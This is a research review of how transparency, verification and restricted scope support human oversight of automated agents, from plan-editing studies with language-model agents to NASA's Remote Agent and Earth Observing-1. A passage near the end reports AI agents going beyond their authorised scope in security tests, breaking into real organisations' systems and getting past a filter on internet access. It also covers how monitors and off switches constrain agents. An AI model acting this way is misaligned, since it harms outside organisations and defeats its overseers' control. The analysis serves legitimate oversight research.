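In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), participants acted as operators sending several kinds of unmanned vehicles on missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended a preferred plan and a second choice. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. Researchers commonly define these levels as the basic plan, the reasoning behind it, and the automation's confidence in its advice. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* cites this experiment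 for examples of all three.

The agent was wrong on three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. As transparency increased, participants performed better and trusted the agent more. Their response times and workload did not rise, whereas earlier research had found that transparency required more time and effort. Even the lowest transparency level normally includes the plan, so the experiment is evidence for adding reasons to a visible plan, but it does not show how hiding the plan would affect operators.

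A later experiment with unmanned vehicles, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found that more transparency helped on every measure. People were better at judging when to use the automation's advice, reached correct decisions faster, reported less workload and trusted the system more. Information about the automation's confidence, however, did not make them more accurate.

Estimates of the benefit's size vary. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, found a large improvement in accuracy and a medium one in speed. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a study of 73 students who chose vehicles for 150 missions, based its sample size on a small to medium effect from its team's earlier work. The meta-analysis also found that transparency made people depend more on the automation, which helps only when the automation is right.

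### Watching a power plant start itself

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) describes three experiments with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. In two of them, the automation consisted of separate controllers, safety devices and programs throughout the plant. According to *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 studies, the new displays showed the automation's activity beside the component it controlled, and crews also received spoken messages. Crews with these displays responded faster, detected more deviations in the plant and found the task less complex.

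Crews reported a better grasp of the situation when a spoken message named the failed equipment and gave the reason for the failure, but not when it left out the reason. Van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that these self-ratings may measure confidence more than understanding.

In the remaining experiment, an automated agent ran the plant's cold start-up procedure. Two extra displays showed which part of the sequence it was executing, its past and upcoming actions, and any alerts. Without them, crews had to infer what the agent was doing from readings such as temperatures and pressures. The displays resembled the timelines that Remote Agent's team watched from the ground. They were expected to help, but crews who had them had the same workload, did no better at reaching their goals, detected fewer deviations and checked information about the plant less often.

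Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews could not watch the plant and the agent at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. This is plausible, but the start-up experiment differed from the other two in both the kind of automation and the position of the information, so we can't tell which caused the different result. Skraaning and Jamieson caution against assuming that transparency will help with automation that acts as an agent.

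### Where the experiments agree

Van de Merwe and colleagues found 17 suitable studies published between 2000 and early 2021. They sorted the studies by what the participants had to do, which explains some of the disagreement between the results.

| Participants' task | Studies | Performance | Workload | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject the automation's proposals | 6 | Better judgement of proposals in three studies, no change in one | No change | Faster in two studies, slower in one, unchanged in one |
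| Supervise the automation and intervene | 5 | Mostly better, but worse detection during the nuclear start-up | Mostly lower, higher in one study | Mostly faster where measured |
| Watch the automation | 6 | Rarely measured | Mixed | Rarely measured |

The evidence is most consistent for tasks where people accept or reject proposals. In three studies, people given more transparency accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the incorrect ones. Greater trust alone would have led them to accept more of both, so the results suggest that the extra information helped them detect mistakes.

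The effect on workload probably depends on how designers present the information. One study found that people supervising a robot in a maze had a higher workload when they had more text to read. In other studies, the information may have saved people the effort of working out what the automation was doing. The evidence is limited, since 12 of the 17 studies used participants with no expertise in the job, often students, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people.

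### Explanations that people accept too easily

Other studies cover models that give a prediction or an answer without carrying out a plan. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) argues that "interpretability" is too vague to measure directly. Its experiments therefore varied how many factors a model used and whether people could see its internal workings, then measured whether people could work out what the model would predict, how far they departed from its predictions, and whether they noticed its errors. Seeing inside a simple model did not help people spot its errors, and could make them worse at it.

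*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people combine their judgement with an AI's, using three datasets and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People who saw the AI's recommendations did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct, and accepting an incorrect one is called *over-reliance*.

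Bansal and colleagues point out that earlier studies had found a benefit from explanations only when the AI was more accurate than both the person and the team. Simple arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose a person accepts the AI's answer a fraction *a* of the time, without any sense of when it is wrong, and otherwise uses her own answer. On average, the team's accuracy is

*a* × (AI's accuracy) + (1 − *a*) × (person's accuracy)

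If the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 70%, an explanation that raises *a*, the share of the AI's advice the person accepts, from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the team's accuracy from 80% to 86%, even though the person is no better at detecting errors. If both are right 80% of the time, the same explanation does not change the team's accuracy. Experiments should therefore report responses to wrong advice separately, because an improvement in overall accuracy may come from persuasion.

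### Editing a language model's plan

A language-model agent can write out a plan that people can inspect and change before it acts. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested how much this helps. They recruited people online to complete six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip, and analysed the results from 248 participants. The agent, which ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a numbered plan and turned each main step into one action.

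He and colleagues divided the participants into four groups. One group could not change anything. Another could add, delete, rewrite or split steps in the plan. A third did not edit the plan but checked each action before it ran, and could approve it, give feedback or replace it. The fourth group did both. Three of the six plans were flawed.

The percentage of correct results in each group was:

| Task | Agent's original plan | No involvement | Edited the plan | Checked the actions | Did both |
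|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78 | 66 | 72 | 75 |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44 | 36 | 42 | 52 |
| Set alarms | Sound | 95 | 75 | 89 | 82 |
| Book flights | Sound | 98 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| Plan a trip | Sound | 6 | 3 | 23 | 22 |
| Average | | 54 | 47 | 53 | 56 |

Editing helped most with the currency exchange. The request involved two trades, but the agent had put both into one step, so it carried out only one. Participants could fix this by splitting the step, though few did. Those who only checked the actions could not add the missing trade, because the plan could not be changed once execution had begun.

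Editing also made good plans worse. The average quality of all three sound plans fell, and the success rate for setting alarms dropped from 95% to 75%. Participants used the delete button more often than the add and split buttons combined, and some thought the plans were too detailed. They may have removed details that the agent needed to fill in its next command, though He and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

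Checking the agent's actions helped most on the trip task. The plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request, a mistake nobody could have found by reading the plan. Across all six tasks, about a third of the runs with a top-quality plan still ended in the wrong result, usually because the agent gave an action the wrong details or could not produce a valid action.

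The results for trust are the most troubling. He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. In the two groups that could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan, and 81% to 97% trusted each sound one. All the plans had a clear, logical structure, and people apparently judged them by that. Treating all trust in the flawed plans as misplaced is a little harsh, since the flawed credit card plan still produced the right result 78% of the time with no human involvement. But the currency plan never worked unless someone edited it, and at least 80% of those who could not edit it trusted it.

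Involvement made people work harder and feel less confident, but their trust did not become more accurate. Doing both raised correct results by an average of only two percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo was already old in 2025, and newer models would probably lose fewer trades, but it is less clear that people would be better at finding the remaining mistakes.

### Reviewing a finished task

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three newer studies using an agent that browses the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent's interface, Magentic-UI, lets people edit the plan, take over the browser and approve important actions. It also records each step with screenshots.

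In the first study, participants sometimes noticed an error without managing to correct it. They asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had not found the price for a child and had estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them worked out the correct saving.

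In another task, the participant believed a record that listed three items added to a shopping cart, though the cart contained only two. The record was easy to read but false, so it was not legible in the sense used here.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers using one of three summaries. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Each type of summary came with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, which also suggests that a sensible list of steps did not help much when the agent had carried out one of them badly.

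For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record and compared this display with the original one. The agent now used GPT-5, and half of its answers were wrong. Participants made 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the original display and 37 out of 48 with the new one, a negligible difference in a study this small. They found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

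Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think the checklist's green ticks may have caused this false confidence. They wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still received a tick, and the new display made the agent's mistakes easier to read but not easier to recognise.

Programmers showed a similar pattern in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). The 36 participants worked with an agent whose output was correct, failed visibly, or contained a defect that caused no obvious failure. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. The experiment varied the agent's output, not whether participants could see its plan, so it mainly shows that people's confidence is a poor guide to how well they have supervised.

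*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs, so people should supervise agents during the task. The trip-planning result supports this, but trip planning was the only one of the six tasks in *Plan-Then-Execute* where checking actions brought a statistically significant improvement. Supervisors also need a useful way to respond. When Magentic-UI stopped to ask for approval, several participants wanted to suggest an alternative but could only accept or reject.

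### When a visible plan is worth having

A plan seems to help most when the person knows something relevant that the automation does not. The operators of unmanned vehicles could compare a recommendation with the commander's intent, and the rover planners who used MAPGEN knew which observations scientists would least mind losing. A plan helps much less when the agent makes a mistake in carrying out a step, as with the estimated aquarium price, or never looks at a relevant source. In those cases, people need to see what the agent assumed and what it left out.

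People can use less of a plan when they have less time. The participants in the third Magentic-UI study had about five minutes for each answer and access to a browser, and many redid the task themselves. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life. Operators who have only seconds, like the pilots who lost track of their autopilot's mode, may be unable to read even a short plan.

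Expertise in the job probably helps. The licensed nuclear crews made good use of information about individual components. Familiarity with AI tools may not help, however. In the study by He and colleagues, people who reported more experience with automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging when the agent's results were correct (a correlation of about −0.2).

The size of a plan matters because people can only check the parts they find. Magentic-UI's users found the complete record repetitive and tiring to read, but they felt lost when a summary removed the context. Many wanted an overview that let them open the details. The nuclear experiments also suggest that information about the automation should appear where operators are already looking.

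What operators gain by finding a mistake in a plan depends on whether the plan is binding. The plans in *Plan-Then-Execute* were binding, so an edit could fix a currency trade or ruin an alarm. Participants could not see which command each step would become until it was too late to change the plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* suggests showing the predicted action beside each step during editing. MAPGEN went further and blocked any move that broke a constraint. The checklists in the Magentic-UI study were not binding, and three participants asked to be able to change a requirement and have the agent act on the change.

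Based on these results, we expect a readable plan to improve supervision when it is short, binding and accompanied by its assumptions, and when a specialist has time to check it against something she knows independently. Otherwise it may mostly increase trust. We are generalising across different tasks and kinds of automation, and none of these experiments varied all of those conditions together.

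Several comparisons that matter for spacecraft and other costly machines are also missing. The nuclear start-up study comes closest to testing the effect of hiding an agent's plan while leaving the agent unchanged, but it measured how well crews monitored the plant, not whether they could redirect the agent by editing its plan. None of the experiments gave operators a symbolic planner's plan and a language model's plan for the same job. In *Plan-Then-Execute* and the Magentic-UI studies, participants spent no more than about an hour and faced little real risk, while Perseverance's staff took a seven-session course and then used their planner for months. With that much practice, people might learn which parts of a plan to distrust, or they might stop checking.

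## Did operators' authority come from readable plans, or from verification and restricted scope?

No experiment has hidden a spacecraft's plan from its operators while leaving its tests, limits and off switch unchanged. The best evidence is the engineering record of the few missions that gave control to onboard software. Two arguments compete to explain that record. The argument from legibility is:

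1. Operators have authority over a system if they can foresee what it will do, redirect it, correct it and stop it.
2. They can do this only if they know the system's goals, its beliefs and its next actions.
3. On Remote Agent and its successors, operators learned these things by reading explicit goals, plans and models.
4. So the operators' authority depended on legibility.

The argument from verification and scope starts from the same definition of authority:

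1. Operators can foresee, redirect, correct and stop a system if tests have established how it behaves, limits rule out serious harm, and something outside the system can turn it off.
2. The tests, limits and switches on these missions would have worked just as well if nobody had been able to read the plan.
3. So the operators' authority depended on verification and restricted scope.

### What Remote Agent was not free to do

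Remote Agent could communicate with the rest of Deep Space 1 only through the RAX manager, a program in the spacecraft's ordinary flight software that also started Remote Agent. Either the ground team or the spacecraft's own fault protection could disable Remote Agent with a single command. The manager then cut off communication before stopping Remote Agent, so it could not issue commands while shutting down. According to Nayak and colleagues, this tight control was important in convincing the project that ground controllers could easily take the spacecraft back.

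The project also limited Remote Agent to 32 of the computer's 128 megabytes of memory and 45% of its processor time. Nayak and colleagues thought that, with the off switch in place, Remote Agent could endanger the spacecraft only by using too much memory, processor time or transmission capacity, or by issuing improper commands. They tested the first danger by making Remote Agent run a script that deliberately used up those resources.

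Remote Agent also had little time to do harm. The two flight scenarios lasted 29 and six hours, about 35 in all, although Chien later put the total at about 48. Havelund and colleagues point out that Remote Agent, as a flight experiment, did not have to meet the testing standards for flight software. The short run and the off switch probably made this exemption easier to accept.

These restrictions support the second argument. The manager either passed messages on or blocked them all, and using it did not require reading a plan.

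### Testing a planner that could not be tested completely

Autonomous software is harder to test than a traditional spacecraft's command sequences, as Pecheur explains in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*. On a traditional mission, human experts decide how to respond when a problem arises, but autonomous software must be programmed in advance to respond to every combination of events. Any set of tests covers only a small fraction of those combinations.

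Realistic test beds were also scarce. On one of Deep Space 1's best, the team could run only ten tests in four weeks, so they ran most tests on cheap, fast equipment and saved the realistic test beds for a few scenarios.

| Equipment | Difference from the spacecraft | What the team tested |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary computers | Different processor and the team's own simulators, running at up to seven times real speed | Hundreds of variations, including about 200 starting states and goals for the planner |
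| One computer with a flight processor | The team's own simulators | The same kinds of variation |
| One test bed with a flight processor, memory and data bus | The project's official simulators | The six failures that were most likely or would do most damage |
| Two test beds with spare flight hardware | Simulators only where real hardware was impractical | The expected scenarios and the safety of the spacecraft |

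Nayak and colleagues report that these tests found more than 800 bugs in six months, while Havelund and colleagues report 100 to 200 over 18 months. They may have counted different things, but the lower figure looks too small because the planner alone accounted for 211 problem reports in 1998.

For most of 1998, the team chose planner tests so that every pair of parameter values occurred together at least once. This missed failures that depended on three values at once. One such failure depended on the time needed to start the engine, the time until the next chance to photograph asteroids, and the length of the turn to the first asteroid. The tests also assumed that no turn took more than 20 minutes, but some took over an hour.

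When the project replaced the six-day scenario with a two-day one, the team no longer had time to repeat all these tests, so they concentrated on the moments when the planner might have to make a new plan. They could not test every moment, but plans that start a minute apart usually have the same structure. In an invented example, the spacecraft can photograph asteroids until 14:00 and needs 20 minutes to turn towards them. A plan that starts at 13:30 can include the turn and a picture, but one that starts at 13:50 cannot, so the structure changes at 13:40.

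The team identified 25 such boundaries by hand and wrote 88 test cases at, near or between them. They found two new bugs. They also calculated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of possible start times, or roughly 14 minutes if the start times covered the whole two days. They prepared a procedure for continuing the experiment if this happened.

From January 1999, the team no longer repaired every bug it found. A change board of senior members examined each proposed repair, down to the lines of code affected, and voted on it. The board rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. As the time left to repeat the tests after each repair shrank, the board often left a bug in place and chose a scenario that would not trigger it. The project later refused to send the patch for the deadlock for the same reason. In these cases, engineers restricted what the software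 would do because they could not verify a repaired version.

### Reading was part of the testing

Several of the team's tests relied on legibility, even though the tests look like evidence against its importance. To guard against improper commands, the engineers responsible for each part of the spacecraft reviewed *execution traces*, records of what Remote Agent did during the expected scenarios. They could do this because they recognised the commands in the traces. The team also automatically checked the traces against the spacecraft's flight rules.

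However, traces can be reviewed without a readable plan, because a neural network issuing the same commands would have left an equally readable trace. The tests at boundary times are better evidence that legibility mattered, because the team found the 25 boundaries from their knowledge of the planner's model. Nobody could have worked out from a table of weights that a plan starting after 13:40 has no turn in it. The change board also needed to understand a bug well enough to know which scenarios would avoid it. Chien adds that the team checked finished plans against a logical specification derived from the planner's model, which a program can do only if the plan is explicit.

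Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, make a more general case for explicit reasons. They want an agent with stated beliefs, goals and plans to make the high-level decisions, while ordinary control software handles movement. A model checker can then explore the agent's possible choices and test a rule such as "the agent never chooses an option that it believes is unsafe". Because the rule refers to a belief, the checker needs access to the agent's beliefs. The paper describes the reasons for a neural network's actions as often "quite opaque".

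Their method verifies only the agent's decisions, not the results, as they openly state. An agent that wrongly believes a valve is closed can pass the check and still cause an accident. They argue that verifying choices is more realistic because nobody can model the real world perfectly. This is reasonable, but operators still need some other protection against false beliefs.

In all these cases, the people who read the models were mostly developers and specialist engineers. Readable models helped them produce evidence that the software was safe, and operators could rely on that evidence without reading the models themselves.

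### Twelve years on Earth Observing-1

Remote Agent ran only briefly, but the software on Earth Observing-1 was the satellite's main operations software for more than 12 years. A short run therefore cannot explain why NASA trusted the Earth Observing-1 software, whose engineers limited the harm it could do in other ways.

Cichy, Chien and colleagues (2004), in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, describe a review in which specialists studied the commands that the software could issue and listed the ways they might damage the satellite. Chien puts the number of hazards at more than 80. For each one, the engineers added protection at several levels. For example, an instrument called Hyperion must not stay on for longer than 19 minutes, or it may overheat:

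- Ground procedures tell operators to look for a matching "off" command within the time limit.
- The planner schedules "on" and "off" together as parts of one activity.
- The executive times the instrument and turns it off if it has been on too long.
- The original flight software shuts it down if the other protections fail.

The lowest level did not depend on the plan. The flight software rejected dangerous commands from any source and could not distinguish the executive's commands from the ground's. All of the executive's commands passed through a single piece of software, the bridge, so operators could take back control by switching the bridge off.

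The levels were not completely independent. Engineers generated some of the executive's checks automatically from the planner's model so that the two would agree, but an error in the model would also appear in the check. Cichy and colleagues published an example of how this could happen. The comment above the rule for calibrating Hyperion states that the instrument's cover must be open, but the rule requires it to be closed, and the generated check contains the same contradiction. The mistake may be only in the comment. A person reading both lines can see that they disagree, but the computer acts only on the rule.

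The engineers could not test every case. They listed 36 quantities that could vary, such as the state of a cover or the number of observations. Even with only two values for each, testing all 2^36 (about 68.7 billion) combinations at three hours per test would take one computer more than 23 million years. Instead, they tested variations around a normal week, and simulated more than six years of operations in the first six months. Before a new version could fly, it had to run without a known failure for a simulated year on ordinary computers, a month on more realistic ones and a week on the flight test beds.

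The engineers also wrote a separate safety monitor, which contained no information about the planner's or executive's models. It checked the commands the software issued during tests and reported any that broke a safety or operating rule. This is the best evidence for the second argument, because the monitor would have worked the same way on commands from a neural network.

The operators then let the software do more in stages. It detected clouds in images in March 2003, carried out plans written on the ground that July, and took its own follow-up pictures in April 2004.

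Testing protected the satellite but did not make its models correct. *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) reports that modelling errors were the most common cause of faults in orbit. In July 2004 the executive did not start a transmission because its model required the transmitter's voltage to be at its working level before the transmitter was on. The voltage actually reached that level only afterwards. The tests had missed the mistake because the test bed had no transmitter and its simulator always reported the working voltage.

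In January 2005 the operators caused a fault by using their authority to turn the transmitter on by hand for an unscheduled contact. The planner's model allowed only changes from off to on and from on to off, so the next scheduled contact, which began by turning the transmitter on, now conflicted with the model, and the planner deleted it. The operators switched the transmitter off after the unscheduled contact, but the planner did not restore the scheduled one.

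Neither fault endangered the satellite. The engineers corrected both by removing a rule from a model, and they could find the rule because it was explicit. The protections at each level would have kept the satellite safe even if the models had been unreadable, but finding the mistakes would have taken much longer.

### Perseverance's planner

The onboard planner on Perseverance has about 56,000 lines of code, and its team verified it mainly through testing and review. Chien reports that by spring 2022 the team had tested individual parts and the whole system, using about a year of the rover's own operations data as test scenarios. The team also reviewed the code together and ran tools that search code for errors without executing it.

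Chien does not claim that these methods remove every error. He cites remaining defect rates per thousand lines of code of 0.1 for the Space Shuttle's highly tested software, 1.4 in a broad survey of software, and 5 to 55 in a survey of military systems. Perseverance's planner would contain about six defects at the Shuttle's rate and about 78 at the broad survey's rate. He sees more promise in formal methods such as model checking, but they handle time, resources and geometry poorly, which all matter in rover planning.

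Readable plan files can help staff notice when a defect in the planner's code produces a strange schedule, but they can't reduce the number of defects. During the rollout, staff caught many more problems on the ground than in flight, though this depended on simulations as well as on reading the plans.

### Testing the two arguments against the four abilities

On all of these missions, operators could stop the software whether or not they could read its plan. Deep Space 1's single command and Earth Observing-1's bridge worked whatever the plan contained. Operators did need a reason to stop the software, such as an engine still running when it should have been off, but a simple time limit could have given them one.

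Operators' ability to redirect a system depended more on explicit goals than on readable plans. They could ask Earth Observing-1 for a picture of a volcano without knowing how the planner would schedule it. They could also add a goal to Remote Agent's profile without understanding the resulting plan, though they had to write the goal correctly.

Tests and plans help operators foresee different things. Remote Agent's team knew from tests that the planner would find a plan at about 99.5% of start times, and they could tell from a particular plan which way the spacecraft would be facing at noon. The tests were better for deciding whether to run the software, and the plan was better for deciding what to do that day.

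Legibility mattered most when engineers had to correct a system. They could repair Earth Observing-1 by removing a single rule because they could find it and understand what it did. But Remote Agent's change board rejected repairs that its members could understand, since there was no time to test them. Correcting a system in service therefore took both legibility and verification.

Operators can stop a system without understanding it, but the tests would not have worked as well without readable models. Verification also explains why managers were willing to let the software run at all. We can't separate the effects cleanly on these missions, because the same teams had explicit plans, extensive tests and strict limits. Learned controllers are a useful comparison because they have the tests and limits without the plans.

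### Learned controllers in orbit

The US Naval Research Laboratory tested a learned policy on the International Space Station on 27 May 2025, five months before InnoCube's first turn. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained in simulation to fly Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 cm wide that moves through the station using fans. Operators gave the robot a target position and orientation. The network computed a force and a torque from the remaining error and the robot's speed and rotation.

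Before the flight, the team tested the network in simulations and on an identical robot that floated on air above a granite table. The network did not perform better than Astrobee's standard controller. In a simulated departure from the dock, it overshot slightly and had a significant orientation error, while the standard controller had little.

On the station, the robot completed eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes. During the first docking attempt, its position error exceeded a preset limit, and the software automatically switched from the network to the standard controller, which held the robot still. A human operator started a second attempt, and the robot docked while out of communication with the ground. The team could not determine why the first attempt had failed, but suspected that the robot's position estimate was wrong. A readable plan would probably not have prevented such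 an error.

InnoCube's network had similarly narrow limits. The software scaled its output so that the network could not request more than the reaction wheels' maximum torque. Djebko and colleagues first tested the network under live control from the ground, during radio contacts of at most 12 minutes. Later the satellite could run it without supervision.

| Software | What it could command | Time allowed | What took over |
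|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent | Part of the spacecraft, including the engine and camera | About 35 hours in two periods | Ordinary flight software |
| Earth Observing-1 | Observations and transmissions, during periods that operators had cleared | Years | Ground commands or the flight software's fault protection |
| Astrobee's network | Force and torque on one small robot | About seven minutes | The standard controller, which held position |
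| InnoCube's network | Three reaction wheels | 15 minutes at a time | A safe idle state |

Operators could redirect and stop both networks without being able to read them, which fits the argument that operators' authority came from verification and restricted scope. But both networks had a much narrower task than any of the planners. Chapin and colleagues also acknowledge that engineers can analyse traditional controllers mathematically but cannot yet verify such networks as thoroughly.

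Both teams trained their networks on the ground. Pecheur warns that a system that keeps changing during operation is especially hard to verify in advance, and suggests checking each change before the system adopts it. These checks would have to run on board, with little time and computing power.

### Handing control to a simpler system

Astrobee's switch to its standard controller is a simple case of *run-time assurance*. A monitor checks a complicated controller while it runs, and a simpler, well-tested controller takes over when the system reaches a set limit. Engineers then need to verify only the monitor, the backup and the mechanism that switches control to the backup.

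The limit must leave the backup enough room to act. Suppose a robot is flying towards a wall at speed *v*, and the backup can brake at a rate *a*. The monitor checks the robot every *T* seconds. In the worst case, the learned controller accelerates towards the wall at the same rate *a* until the next check. By then the robot has travelled *vT* + ½*aT*² and reached a speed of *v* + *aT*, and it still needs room to stop. The learned controller can therefore keep control only while the distance *d* to the wall satisfies

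*d* > *vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)² / 2*a*

For example, a robot moving at 0.2 metres per second, with *a* = 0.1 metres per second squared and one check per second, must hand over control when it is 0.7 metres from the wall. The monitor needs to know the robot's position and speed, but not the network's goal.

This guarantee depends on accurate measurements. If Astrobee misjudged its own position, a limit based on that position could fail. The backup also needs a safe state to switch to. Astrobee can hover and InnoCube can tumble, but Cassini could not safely pause its burn at Saturn.

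### Can anyone restrict the scope of a general agent?

On all these spacecraft, engineers could list the commands and work out the worst each could do. A language-model agent with access to a web browser or a computer's command line has no such list. It can write almost any command, and the effects depend partly on computers its developers do not control.

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had gone outside their authorised scope during security tests and broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's tests had been set up incorrectly. OpenAI later reported that another agent had got past a filter meant to restrict its internet access, and the company paused much of its work with its most capable models. The developers could still stop their agents, but only after the agents had exceeded their limits. Some of the restrictions were missing or faulty,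 so these cases show that developers have to test restrictions as carefully as NASA's engineers tested Remote Agent's off switch, not that restricting scope is useless.

Developers can restrict a general agent using ordinary software outside the model, much as the RAX manager did. They can run it on an isolated computer, let it change only certain files, and limit its time and spending. An agent with these limits and no network connection might be nearly as easy to contain as InnoCube's network. But people want general agents to send messages, buy things and use other companies' systems. Each new permission adds effects that nobody has reviewed, and shutting the agent down won't undo effects such as a sent email or a payment.

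A monitor that reads only commands, like Earth Observing-1's, would also be harder to build for a learned policy. A program can check "Do not leave Hyperion on for more than 19 minutes" without knowing why the instrument is on. "Do not act outside your task" is harder to check, because the same command to copy a file might be part of a routine backup or the first step of a theft. To tell them apart, a monitor or a person needs to know the command's purpose, which NASA's engineers could find in an explicit goal or plan.

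## Can operators read and correct what a system believes?

A plan or a safety limit can fail if the system's estimate of the machine's condition is wrong. Astrobee's first docking attempt, for example, may have failed because the robot's estimate of its position was wrong. Remote Agent kept its belief state as an explicit list of components and their conditions, which operators could read and overrule. A neural network keeps no such list, but researchers can often decode similar information from its activations.

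### How Livingstone found a fault

*A Model-Based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* (Williams and Nayak, 1996) presented Livingstone, the program that became Remote Agent's diagnosis module. Livingstone performs *model-based diagnosis*, comparing a machine's sensor readings with a model's predictions and then searching for faults that would explain any difference.

Engineers describe each type of component by its modes, the conditions it can be in. A valve can be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed. Each mode has constraints, such as no flow in or out of a closed valve. A command moves the component from one normal mode to another, and a failure, whose probability the engineers set, moves it to a fault mode. The model also contains the connections between components. If a valve receives its commands through an electronic driver, it cannot respond while the driver is off.

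The models are deliberately coarse. Other software turns each reading into a category such as low, nominal or high before Livingstone receives it. Muscettola and colleagues found such models quick to write and robust to changes in the hardware. If designers choose a valve that gives more thrust, the model stays the same even though "nominal" now means a higher thrust.

Suppose the executive commands a switch off, but the switch's position sensor still reads "on". The model predicts a reading of "off" if the switch responded and the sensor works, so at least one of those assumptions is false. Researchers call such an impossible combination of assumptions a *conflict*, the same idea as the nogoods that MAPGEN displayed to rover planners.

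Conflicts make the search fast enough to run on board. Thirty components with three modes each would have about 200 trillion combinations. The conflict lets Livingstone skip every combination in which both the switch and its sensor are working, which rules out a fault in the camera alone. It then looks for the most likely combination that agrees with all the readings.

This example assumes a 0.001 chance that the switch sticks and a 0.005 chance that the position sensor has failed. Both figures are invented, though Muscettola and colleagues say that spacecraft sensors are often less reliable than the hardware they measure. With these figures, a failed sensor is five times as likely as a stuck switch. A second sensor measures the current through the switch and also has a 0.005 chance of failure. The table assumes that the faults are independent and that a failed sensor gives the misleading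 reading in question.

| Explanation | Position sensor reads "on" | Current also reads zero | Current also reads 0.3 amps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position sensor has failed | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025 |
| Switch is stuck on | 0.001 | 0.001 × 0.005 = 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| Better explanation | Sensor, by 5 to 1 | Sensor, by 1,000 to 1 | Switch, by 40 to 1 |

A stuck switch would let current flow, so a reading of zero would require the current sensor to have failed as well, and two independent faults are much less likely than one. By the same reasoning, a reading of 0.3 amps makes a stuck switch the likelier explanation. In an example from Bernard and colleagues with that reading, Livingstone infers that the switch is still on and suggests resending the command. It finds such repairs with the same model, by searching for commands that restore what the executive needs with the least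 effort.

During the flight on 21 May 1999, the team simulated failures of an electronics unit, a sensor and a thruster. Remote Agent reactivated the unit, switched to other thrusters, and correctly identified the sensor, rather than the device it measured, as faulty. In JPL's press release, Marc Rayman compared the task to working out whether a car's warning light means a bad engine or a bad light. The team had chosen and tested these faults beforehand, so the flight is good evidence that the method works on board, but weaker evidence of how it would handle unexpected faults.

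An operator who reads only the leading explanation can be misled even when its probability is calculated correctly. With the position sensor alone, odds of 5 to 1 in favor of a failed sensor leave about one chance in six that the switch is stuck. Livingstone concentrates on a few of the most likely explanations to save time. A display that lists the switch as "off" and the sensor as "failed" hides the possibility of a stuck switch unless it also shows the alternatives.

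### Overruling a diagnosis

Operators could follow Livingstone's conclusions in Stanley, a ground program that drew a schematic of the spacecraft showing the inferred condition of its parts. If they disagreed, the full design let them send two kinds of message. MI_HEALTH_UPDATE changed the diagnosis of a named device, for instance from "failed" to "healthy". EXEC_POLICY_UPDATE barred or permitted the use of a device regardless of its diagnosis.

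Suppose Livingstone wrongly diagnoses a camera's switch as stuck off. The ground team compares the camera's temperature with past readings, sees that the camera must be receiving power, and sends a health update declaring the switch healthy. The current plan continues unchanged, and the planner receives the correction when the executive requests the next plan. Operators who want to use the camera sooner have to interrupt the current plan and force a new one.

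The two possible mistakes in such a message have different consequences. If operators declare a broken device healthy, Remote Agent tries to use it, repeats the diagnosis and eventually marks it as failed again. Pell and colleagues expected this to waste time but not to cause serious harm. That seems fair for a long cruise but optimistic for a flyby that lasts minutes. If operators declare a working device failed while it is in use, Livingstone responds as if it had found the fault itself, and recovery begins at once.

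Operators also had to correct the record after a repair. Once Remote Agent had declared a device failed, only a health update could bring it back into use. Without one, the planner would avoid a camera even after engineers had restored it with low-level commands.

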